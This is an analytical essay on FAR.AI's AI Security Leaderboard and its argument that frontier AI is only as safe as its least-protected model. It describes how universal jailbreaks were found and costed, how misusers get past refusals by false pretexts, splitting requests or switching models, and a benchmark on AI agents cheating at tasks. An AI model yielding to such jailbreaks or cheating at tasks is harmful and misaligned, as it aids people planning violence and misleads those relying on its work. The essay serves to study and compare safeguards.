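# FAR.AI's argument that frontier AI is only as safe as its least-protected model

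## The argument and the terms it uses

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, California, argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its least-protected model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies try to stop their models from helping anyone who wants to do harm, such as making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's computers. But each company protects only its own models, and someone refused by one model can take the same request to another. If people with harmful plans do that, the public's safety depends more on the least-protected model than on the best-protected one.

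FAR.AI made the claim that frontier AI is only as safe as its least-protected model in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the post that launched its public ranking of frontier models on 29 July 2026. The ranking orders models by how hard it is to get past their protection. FAR.AI also released a technical report on the tests and a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of known attacks that it thinks every frontier model should withstand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the tests, while FAR.AI estimated that a reliable way past the protection of either Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro or SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 would cost less than $300.

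Until then developers had described their protection in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with the one before it. An outsider could learn from this whether a company had improved, but not whether its rival was doing better. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the policy institute GovAI, starts from the same complaint, that there is no agreed way to compare protection across models.

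### FAR.AI's ties to developers and regulators

FAR.AI both ranks the AI industry and works for it. It tests unreleased models for many frontier developers, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), whose co-author Adam Gleave is FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive. One of those models was OpenAI's GPT-5. According to FAR.AI's account in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it bypassed all of the model's real-time protections, and OpenAI addressed the vulnerability before release.

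FAR.AI takes at most 10% of its revenue from for-profit AI developers, under the policy in *We are committed to transparency*. It may sign confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, so it often can't discuss what it finds in them, but it promises never to sign away its freedom to comment on released models. Most of its named backers are outside the industry. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund among the main backers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, supports the AI Safety Fund.

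The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, chose FAR.AI to lead a three-year consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consortium will supply the Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. GovAI is a subcontractor, so its agreement about the missing yardstick is not fully independent. Another subcontractor, Nemesys Insights, supplied experts who reviewed the leaderboard's test questions.

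A common minimum standard would increase demand for the kind of testing that FAR.AI does, and European officials who adopted its standard would be taking it from their own adviser. However, FAR.AI sent the full report to frontier companies for factual corrections before publishing, and its closeness to them gives it evidence that few outsiders could collect. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview about the launch on The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave said he took a serious finding to one developer, which told him it was "not on our roadmap", and then took the same kind of finding to another, which treated it as a top-priority emergency.

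### Safeguards, jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

Safeguards are the technical measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses a similar definition that covers both harmful information and harmful actions. Developers build some safeguards into the model through refusal training, which teaches it to turn down harmful requests. Other safeguards work outside the model. Filters check what the user sends and what the model sends back, and monitors check the reasoning that many current models write before they answer.

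The outer layers catch things that refusal training misses. Gleave said on The Cognitive Revolution that his team can usually get a model to help, but struggles to stop it from spelling out the harmful plan in its reasoning, where a monitor can detect it. Developers differ in how many of these layers they use and how well they build them.

A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A single jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next, so it may be of little use to a person trying to build a weapon, who has many questions. FAR.AI therefore counts universal jailbreaks, which in its tests are reusable jailbreaks that each work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a risk domain, such as explosives or cyberattacks. Gleave explained that in the cyber domain, the model would have to help not only find bugs in code but also turn them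 into working attacks and use those attacks to break into systems.

"Universal" thus means universal within a domain. FAR.AI uses this definition because the domains correspond roughly to different groups of people. Those who extort companies with ransomware mostly do not build improvised bombs, and a bomb-maker does not need a jailbreak that also works on malware. Gleave conceded that the field may focus too much on universal jailbreaks, since a narrow one that extracts the one difficult step in making a weapon could do great harm. He defended the measure on the grounds that finding a new jailbreak for every question takes so much work that many attackers would give up.

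The leaderboard reports results as a cost to jailbreak, FAR.AI's estimate of how many dollars a misuser with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. (A misuser, here and below, is a person or group that wants a model's help to do serious harm.) Few misusers have those tools, so the figure is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a misuser would actually spend. A high figure also doesn't mean that a model is secure. Less than a week after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave noted that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, though it was one of the two models FAR.AI had not broken in its own tests.

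### Why weapons and cyberattacks

FAR.AI tested five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), gives two reasons for the choice. First, models are already highly capable in these areas and are improving fast. Second, developers have put more work into safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks than into any others, so a model with weak safeguards there probably has weak safeguards elsewhere too. The second reason is an inference, since the team ran no tests in other areas, but it seems fair.

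Safeguards matter more in some domains than in others. Gleave contrasted cybersecurity with biology in a talk eight months before the launch, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025). He doubted that anyone could stop attackers from using AI to break into computers, and hoped defenders would use the same AI to find and fix flaws first. Biology has no such remedy, because the human body can't be patched like software. If that is right, a badly protected model does more lasting damage in biology than in cybersecurity, where better software can make up for some of the safeguards' failures.

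### The steps of the argument

FAR.AI doesn't number its steps. Put in order, they run like this:

1. Protection differs greatly between frontier models.
2. A misuser whom one model refuses can reach another at little cost.
3. The less-protected models are capable enough to give real uplift, meaning that they raise a person's ability to cause harm beyond what other means, such as search engines and textbooks, already allow.
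4. So strong safeguards at some developers add little by themselves.
5. So every developer should meet a common minimum.

FAR.AI tested only the claim that protection differs between models. It ran the same attacks on the leading models of four developers and counted the attacks that got through.

The claim that attackers will switch models rests on plausibility. Timm and colleagues write that terrorists and other attackers stopped by one model "could potentially shop around" for another. The launch post makes a stronger claim, that a refused attacker will probably try several. Neither source offers data on what people do after a refusal. Opening a second account is easy, but the argument holds only if a good share of dangerous people do so and keep trying until they reach a model that complies.

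For its claim about uplift, FAR.AI relies on other people's evaluations of what frontier models can do. Its own tests checked whether an answer was specific, on topic and detailed enough to act on, but not whether it was correct or would take a misuser further than a library would. Timm and colleagues list this among their limitations. It matters because a jailbreak can make a model worse at the task, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. Gleave said in the podcast interview that a group at ETH Zurich had trained models to refuse mathematics questions, jailbroken them, and seen accuracy fall by as much as 92%, while a later study at Anthropic had found almost no loss in recent frontier models. He concluded that nobody should count on the tax for safety. But FAR.AI can't say how much ability survived in most of the models it ranked, because it had no versions without safeguards to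 compare the jailbroken answers with.

In this argument, "weakest" means least protected, not least capable. The conclusion that "strong safeguards add little" follows from unequal protection only if the poorly protected models are capable enough for the misuser's purpose. If the least-protected model were far less capable than the best models, safeguards on the best models would still achieve a good deal, because a misuser they turned away would have to use a much less capable one.

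The last step, to a common minimum, also requires a view about which models should have to meet it. In his 2025 talk, Gleave argued that developers should safeguard every model that passes an absolute threshold of dangerous capability, not only the most capable model. He thought the threshold might rise as society becomes better prepared, but that it shouldn't rise just because someone has released a stronger model. A model that can help with a weapon in July can still do so in December, even if newer models score higher on benchmarks.

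A minimum must also be achievable, and FAR.AI argues that its proposal requires no new defences. It says that known defences exist for every weakness it found, and that some developers already use them in commercial products.

### The title and the text

The launch post states its central claim twice, and the two versions are inconsistent. The subtitle reads "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". Taken literally, this describes a weakest-link case, in which total protection equals that of the least-protected model. On this reading, Anthropic could double the strength of its safeguards and the public would be no safer, as long as some other model remained open to misuse.

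Further down, FAR.AI makes a much weaker claim, that overall security "greatly depends on the weakest collection of reachable, frontier models". "Greatly depends" allows that better-protected models may also matter. "Collection" implies that the problem is a group of poorly protected models, so fixing only the worst one would not solve it. "Reachable" limits the claim to models that a misuser can access.

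That last qualification raises the question of which models to compare. All the models on the leaderboard are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's service. But users can also reach open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Gleave expects misuse to move to these models if every American developer adopts the best safeguards now in use.

Just before the weaker version of the claim, FAR.AI describes what happens after a model refuses a misuser's request. It says the misuser will probably try several models, and the outcome then depends on which of three things happens first: they give up or settle for something less severe, their attempts become conspicuous enough for security staff to notice, or they find a model whose safeguards they can break.

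This account fits the text of the post but not its title. Each refusal takes up the misuser's time, tries their patience, and gives someone another chance to notice them. The more models refuse, the more likely the misuser is to give up or be caught before succeeding. Safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore do some good even while Grok 4.5 is easy to break. So by FAR.AI's own account, the strong reading is false, at least for misusers who have to search for a model that will comply.

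The argument that frontier AI is only as safe as its least-protected model is closer to the truth for misusers who already know which model is easiest to break than for those who have to search for it. Those who know will start with that model, so the safeguards on better-protected models won't wear them down or catch them. Gleave seems to have had such people in mind when he said in 2025 that bad actors would gravitate to the most vulnerable model. A public leaderboard makes that model easier to identify, though FAR.AI withheld the details of the jailbreaks that worked.

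The case for a common minimum does not depend on the strong reading. It requires only that a fair number of misusers move on to other models after a refusal and that those models can help them. The strong reading implies that a developer's safeguards give the public no benefit until its rivals match them, while the weak reading implies that they delay misuse and lead to some arrests in the meantime. The size of both effects depends on how people behave after a refusal.

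## How unequally frontier models are protected

FAR.AI's evidence that protection is unequal comes from one experiment, which it ran in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026 on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The gap in the number of successful attacks is large and almost certainly real, but the gap in dollars, which FAR.AI put at the top of its announcement, is much less certain.

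### The requests, the attacks and the grading

Timm and colleagues began with 360 requests that no model should fulfil, 72 in each of the five domains. Half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whoever asked. The other half are less technical but state the harmful aim openly. The team drafted most of the requests with a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Other open-weight models then rated the technical questions, because closed models often refused to rate them. Two outside experts also reviewed each technical question. They agreed less often in chemistry and explosives than in other domains, since the same facts can be useful for both manufacturing and bomb-making.

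Without a jailbreak, the models answered almost none of the 360 requests, even when the team tried each one ten times. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15, including seven of the 36 technical questions on radiological and nuclear threats. Apart from those lapses, the four models responded to plain requests in much the same way.

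The team collected 67 building blocks for attacks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) put together another 500 from the building blocks that tend to work in practice, without tailoring them to any particular model.

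Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests and all four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in three rounds, treating each domain separately:

1. In the first round, each attack faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on four.
2. Survivors faced 24 different requests and had to succeed on half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests in the domain. Those that succeeded on at least 54, or 75%, counted as universal jailbreaks.

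The screening probably lost few good attacks. One that works three times in four has about a 97% chance of passing the first round.

There were too many answers to grade by hand, so three automated graders, all running on a small OpenAI model, graded them. One judged whether the answer complied, another whether it was on topic, and the third whether it contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed all three. To check the graders, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

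Those error rates may be slightly too low. FAR.AI calculated them after rechecking only the 84 answers on which the graders and the staff disagreed, which could only increase agreement between the two. Before the recheck, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

Either way, the graders mostly undercount successes. False alarms at these rates could not produce 54 successes out of 72, so the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI counted are real. But if the graders miss nearly a quarter of successes, an attack that works on every request will score about 76%, barely above the threshold, and one that works on 85% of requests will usually fall short. Grok and Gemini are therefore probably more vulnerable than their counts suggest. The same error is unlikely to have hidden many jailbreaks in the Anthropic and OpenAI models, because FAR.AI's staff labelled 100 randomly chosen answers each from Claude Opus 4.7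 and GPT-5.5 and, after the second look, found no jailbreaks among them.

### What got through

The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks for each model, along with FAR.AI's three sets of cost figures. A jailbreak counts once if it was universal in at least one domain. The two columns headed "formula" leave out biology.

| Model | Found by random search (of 1,000) | Found by expert choice (of 500) | Average spent per jailbreak found | Formula, with screening | Formula, without screening |
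|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206 | $719–$954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581 | $1,900–$6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Luck can't explain why none of the attacks on Claude succeeded. If Claude had been as easy to break as Gemini, the chance that 1,000 random attacks would all fail would have been less than one in ten million.

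Of the 500 attacks the expert red-teamer put together, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random attacks. Someone with similar experience would need one or two tries to jailbreak Grok, and the cost would hardly matter. Expert attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains at once. Each model was vulnerable to expert and random attacks in nearly the same domains, with a correlation of 0.93, so the expert attacks did not expose new kinds of weakness.

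The gap also seems to depend on the developer rather than the particular release, at least over one generation. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in them either. Grok 4.5 was better protected than Grok 4.3 in biology, but in the other four domains it had about as many universal jailbreaks or more.

### What the dollar figures measure

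*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost varies by "more than a hundredfold", from $58 for Grok to more than $14,000 for the two best-protected models. These two numbers come from different calculations.

The $58 appears to be an average, what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying back, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each makes about $3,650 for Grok, and 18 at $278 makes about $5,000 for Gemini. For Claude and GPT this would mean dividing by zero. FAR.AI gave those two a lower bound instead, taken from a separate formula for what a misuser would spend to find a first universal jailbreak. In simplified form:

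cost = price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

A candidate is one attack from the pool. The formula assumes that a misuser saves attempts by first trying each candidate on eight requests and dropping it if fewer than four succeed. The misuser then continues to a total of 103 attempts with each surviving candidate to confirm that it is reliable. If a share *s* of the candidates survives, the average is 8 + 95*s* attempts per candidate. The formula also raises the cost when the working jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

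Grok in chemistry is a rough example of how the formula works. The formula gives a cost of $102 for a misuser who screens candidates and $719 for one who skips screening and makes all 103 attempts with every candidate. Screening makes the search about seven times cheaper, so it must reduce the average to about 15 attempts per candidate. Each attempt cost at most 9 cents, since at least 40,000 attempts cost $3,650 in total. At 9 cents each, 15 attempts cost about $1.35, so $102 covers about 75 candidates.

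Grok's weakest domain depends on which calculation is used. The launch post gives an average of $24 for cyber, making it Grok's cheapest domain. Under the formula, cyber costs $206, more than any other domain except biology. The most likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same idea, which raises the cost under the formula but doesn't affect the average.

The $14,200 figure needs more care, because zero successes in 1,000 tries doesn't prove that no jailbreak exists. If one attack in 10,000 worked on Claude, the pool would hold more than 10,000 universal jailbreaks, yet a random sample of 1,000 attacks would still miss all of them about nine times in ten. The result does rule out high success rates. If three attacks in 1,000 worked, a sample of that size would contain no successes only about 5% of the time. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that the true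 rate is lower than that, and that a misuser who picked attacks at random would have to try at least 334 on average.

That limit depends only on the number of tries, so every model that withstands 1,000 of them gets the same limit, whether the attacks nearly worked or failed completely. To convert the limit into dollars, FAR.AI also needed a price per attempt, and it seems to have used the same price for every model. A misuser who made 103 attempts with each of 334 candidates would make about 34,400 attempts, so a total of $14,200 works out to 41 cents per attempt. Yet FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 bound for Grok in biology, where it also found no successful attack, although an attempt on Grok cost at most 9 cents. A random search that cost $3,650 for all five domains together can't show that success in one of them would cost $14,200.

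The bound also seems to ignore the savings from screening, since it is $14,200 whether or not the misuser screens candidates. For Grok and Gemini, screening cuts the cost by a factor of 4 to 11. Against a well-protected model, a misuser who screens candidates would drop nearly all of them after eight attempts, so 334 candidates would cost $14,200 only if each attempt cost more than $5.

So the fairer comparison in dollars uses the figures without screening, where the two best-protected models cost at least 15 to 20 times as much to jailbreak as Grok and 2 to 7 times as much as Gemini. Even then, measuring in dollars makes a model look safer if its developer charges more, a problem that counting candidates avoids. A random search would go through about 16 candidates to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, 56 for Gemini and at least 334 for Claude or GPT. That is at least 21 times as many as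 for Grok and 6 times as many as for Gemini. Since 334 is a minimum, the true gap may well be more than a hundredfold, but FAR.AI's test doesn't establish that.

The order of the models is better supported. Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs with different screening rules and definitions of "universal", and with stricter or looser reliability tests. Grok was the cheapest to break every time, followed by Gemini.

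### The exception in biology

In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert also found none for Claude, GPT or Grok 4.5, although ten of the expert's attacks had worked on Grok 4.3.

The reason is probably that all four developers put an extra barrier around biology. When FAR.AI sent its biology requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's systems blocked all of them before the model began to answer. Google DeepMind's blocked nearly all, OpenAI's about nine in ten and SpaceXAI's about eight in ten. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI blocked no cyber or explosives requests this way. Both companies evidently know how to build such a barrier but had used it mainly for biology, though SpaceXAI's also blocked about four in ten chemistry requests.

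In FAR.AI's own test, the evidence of unequal protection is weakest in biology. This is awkward for its argument because, by Gleave's reasoning, a badly protected model would do the most lasting damage in that domain.

The exception is uncertain because the automated graders did worst in biology, where they missed a third of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% bar. Ten attacks cleared the bar on Grok 4.3, so it can't be impossible to meet, but some good biology jailbreaks may have fallen just short.

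Other testers have also had more success in biology than FAR.AI did. Two days before the leaderboard came out, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the technology company Cisco had obtained biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Their success rate reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. FAR.AI's attacks consisted of one message and sometimes a scripted follow-up, so they would miss weaknesses that appear only in longer conversations.

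The exception may not extend beyond these four developers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, an earlier comparison of a wider range of models, used how often models refused harmful questions to judge their biological safeguards, and concluded that most frontier models' safeguards were inadequate. It also found that open-weight models scored notably lower on biological risk than closed ones, though the two groups were similar in other areas.

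Still, tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found that biology is better protected than most subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Xander Davies said that finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. This is consistent with developers having made safeguards on biology hard, but not impossible, to bypass.

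### What the test left out

FAR.AI's largest omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses until something works. Timm and colleagues excluded them because they cost too much to run at this scale. They also note that adaptive attacks are most useful against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to fail. The test therefore probably overstates the robustness of Claude and GPT more than that of Grok and Gemini, which fixed attacks already broke.

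FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute had found one in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness before release. The institute could not properly test the final version, so it is unclear whether the fix worked or FAR.AI's attacks were too weak to find the weakness. The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported for GPT-5.6 Sol makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

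The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, also got past all four companies' protections in covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Each produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), which drew on the GAO's summary. Two plans described a mass-casualty bombing and two an attack on the electrical grid, including targets and timing. The GAO identified the platforms only by letter, so its results can't be used to rank them. It also needed only one plan from each, which is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, and the developers have since replaced the models. But the tests show that in the spring a determined team could get dangerous help even from the models of the two developers that did best in July.

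FAR.AI tested the models only in conversation, without letting them use tools or work through a task on their own as agents. This limitation matters most in cyber, where a misuser may want the model to carry out an attack and not just describe it. FAR.AI also did not check whether answers were correct, so it counted a jailbreak that yields working instructions the same as one that yields confident but wrong ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a finer scale. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale grades each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

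The leaderboard also doesn't penalize refusing too much, so a developer could do well on it by refusing to discuss chemistry at all. Anthropic's system correctly blocked all 360 plain requests before Claude could answer, but FAR.AI did not test how many harmless chemistry or security questions the same system would block.

Differences in the models' settings hardly affect the ranking. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did less reasoning in the first round than Grok and Gemini. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this put the two top-ranked models at a disadvantage. Gemini's answers had a shorter length limit, which may have cut off fewer than one in 1,000 of them.

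A more serious worry is that a company that has hired FAR.AI to test its unreleased models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, may be familiar with FAR.AI's building blocks and so do better against them than against an unfamiliar tester's.

### The picture in December 2026

All four developers have since released newer models. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but on 11 November *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave the July figures. Checking whether the ranking holds for current models therefore means relying on other people's tests, none of which measures quite the same thing.

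The closest is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched at the beginning of December. Two of its 17 benchmarks measure how often a single attempt at a jailbreak gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The results for three models from November are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
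| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI is still ahead of Google DeepMind, but only by a factor of two to four. An attacker would need about 70 attempts on average to get one harmful answer about chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and about 18 to get one from Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are for single answers, so they can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks. They do suggest that, despite OpenAI's zero in July, its safeguards were hard to break with these attacks rather than unbreakable. There is also no sign of a biology exception, since all three models gave harmful answers slightly more often in biology than in chemistry. The two benchmarks use different requests, though, and one may be harder.

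Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money. In the contest of 16 to 27 November, the hardest of the 24 models to break was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which failed on 0.3% of attempts. The easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron family, at 11.4%. This 38-fold spread came from attacks by people who could adapt as they went, so it answers one of the main objections to FAR.AI's method. Of the 4,508 participants, only 1,179 broke any model.

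Most press coverage of the tracker was about a different benchmark, which measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though Grok 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse still (InternetUA, 2026, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*). The order is much like FAR.AI's, but cutting corners on a coding task doesn't make a model easier for a terrorist to use, so this is at best weak evidence that the same companies are careful about both cheating and misuse.

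The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five sets of tests, one of which checks whether refusals hold up under common attacks. The index fills two gaps in FAR.AI's method. First, it pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same kind and lowers the scores of models that refuse both. Second, it covers open-weight models, which it runs without outside filters because someone determined to misuse a downloaded model would do the same. Nvidia and Microsoft, which build models themselves, helped develop the index's list of risks, and Gray Swan supported that work, so the two December projects are not fully independent of each other or of the industry.

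Grok is the hardest to rank. The security vendor F5 also ranks models, and F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third with a score of 93.3, behind Claude Sonnet 5 (98.0) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (94.6). SpaceXAI may have greatly improved its safeguards since July, or F5's index, which covers security in general rather than help with weapons, may measure something else.

Davies reported that for some models the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, a jump as large as most of the gaps between developers. Protection can also change without a new release. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity group SecureBio describes a test of how models handle dangerous biology questions, on which scores shift from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that providers keep adjusting the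 safeguards around their models. Any ranking from a single week in July would have been out of date by December, however careful the testing.

Frontier models are still unequally protected, and OpenAI's are still better protected than Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's models still do well wherever someone has tested them, but the measures used are less similar to FAR.AI's. The July result for SpaceXAI may no longer apply.

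Davies reported that capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance across the models the institute tested, and concluded that resistance comes from the developer's engineering work, not from making the model smarter. If so, a highly capable model can easily be poorly protected.

The institute bypassed the safeguards of every model it tested, but open-weight models took about one-fifteenth of the effort. FAR.AI's separate tests also suggest that open-weight models are poorly protected. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, reported rates of up to 99.4% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither model was on the July leaderboard, so its bottom two were the least protected only among the four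 models FAR.AI chose to compare.

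## Whether people refused by one model turn to another

Unequal protection helps a misuser only if they go looking for a less-protected model. FAR.AI assumes, without data, that many will.

Nobody has measured how often misusers switch to another model after being refused or banned. Doing so would require following a refused user from one company's records into another's, and each company sees only its own. The available evidence is one interview study, a handful of cases from developers' threat reports, a government warning about cyberattacks, and decades of research on what criminals do when something blocks them. It suggests that organised groups do switch, though they often try the same model again first. Many people who act on impulse probably don't switch.

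### What Boko Haram did after a refusal

The best direct evidence comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram and published the results in July 2026 as *"God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI"*. She held 57 interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They told her both of the group's factions had used AI to troubleshoot weapons, plan attacks and design explosive devices, and they named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek as the tools.

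Some of the group's requests seemed harmless, such as how to repair a vehicle. The models sometimes refused plainly dangerous requests. ADF Magazine reports that the former members called these restrictions "manageable rather than prohibitive". They gave the model a false reason for asking, broke the request into smaller parts, or asked their foreign trainers for help. They also tried again from another account or with another model.

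In *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), a Lawfare podcast, Juelich said that safeguards differ between providers, that group members who met a refusal would "just pivot to a different model", and that they kept accounts with several providers for this reason. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* likewise describes operatives who used several tools so that they could get from one what another had refused.

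This is switching in FAR.AI's sense, but the group also had other reasons to keep several accounts. Members compared answers from different models to see which was most useful, and they would have done so even if no model had ever refused. A user who tries again from a second account with the same company gets around a ban without needing a less-protected rival, so that isn't switching either.

Boko Haram was also unusually well equipped to switch models. Each faction had a dedicated AI team, which ASIS International puts at five to 20 people. With help from Islamic State contacts abroad, the teams managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, so a specialist could try another model in a few minutes. Foreign trainers brought laptops and taught commanders how to get past safeguards, in one case at a session for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Ordinary fighters generally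 couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions up the chain of command.

The study can't show how common any of this was. It consists of testimony, not server logs, as the counterterrorism expert Dexter Ingram points out. Published accounts of the study give no figures for how often the models refused, how often members then changed models, or how often the second model helped. All 27 people in the study come from two factions of one insurgency.

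The evidence is also old for AI, covering 2023 to mid-2025, with most of the use dating from 2024. AI companies responded that their safeguards have improved since then, which is true of at least some of them. But better safeguards at some companies could make switching more common. Someone who could get past a model's safeguards in ten minutes had little reason to try another. If that now takes hours, and a rival model's safeguards can still be bypassed quickly, switching becomes easier.

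Juelich accepts the strong reading of FAR.AI's claim. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," she said in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), adding that one provider's strong safeguards don't make society safer while other providers don't care. Her interviews support a more modest conclusion, that a trained group could get around refusals, partly by changing models. The refusals may still have hindered the group, and it evidently didn't settle on whichever model was easiest to misuse.

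### What developers see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Most cases concern a single user or group, and few show what happened after a refusal.

The clearest example of switching is in OpenAI's *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (February 2026). A user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who was about to become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later came back for help editing a progress report, which indicated that a campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned of the switch only because the user returned. It concluded that operations like this one don't always rely on a single AI model.

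In other cases, people used several tools with no sign that a refusal was the reason. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes a Russian propaganda operation, which it calls Stop News, that had returned to ChatGPT after earlier bans. The operators used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. They seem to have used those models because they needed video.

Several of the best-documented attackers kept using the same model instead of switching to a less-protected one. Google's *AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a hacker with links to China who, after Gemini refused to help, lied about who they were and tried again. That same month, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. According to ISACA, Claude carried out 80–90% of each operation, with people stepping in at only four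 to six decision points. The group deceived Claude about their purpose and kept using it, although Anthropic's safeguards were among the industry's strongest.

A misuser who knows that a new pretext often works would try one on the same model before opening an account elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested 27 leading models in 2026 on about 2,500 prompts drawn from real cases. Ingram reports that the models complied 17% of the time at baseline, but 42% of the time when the testers said the request was for research.

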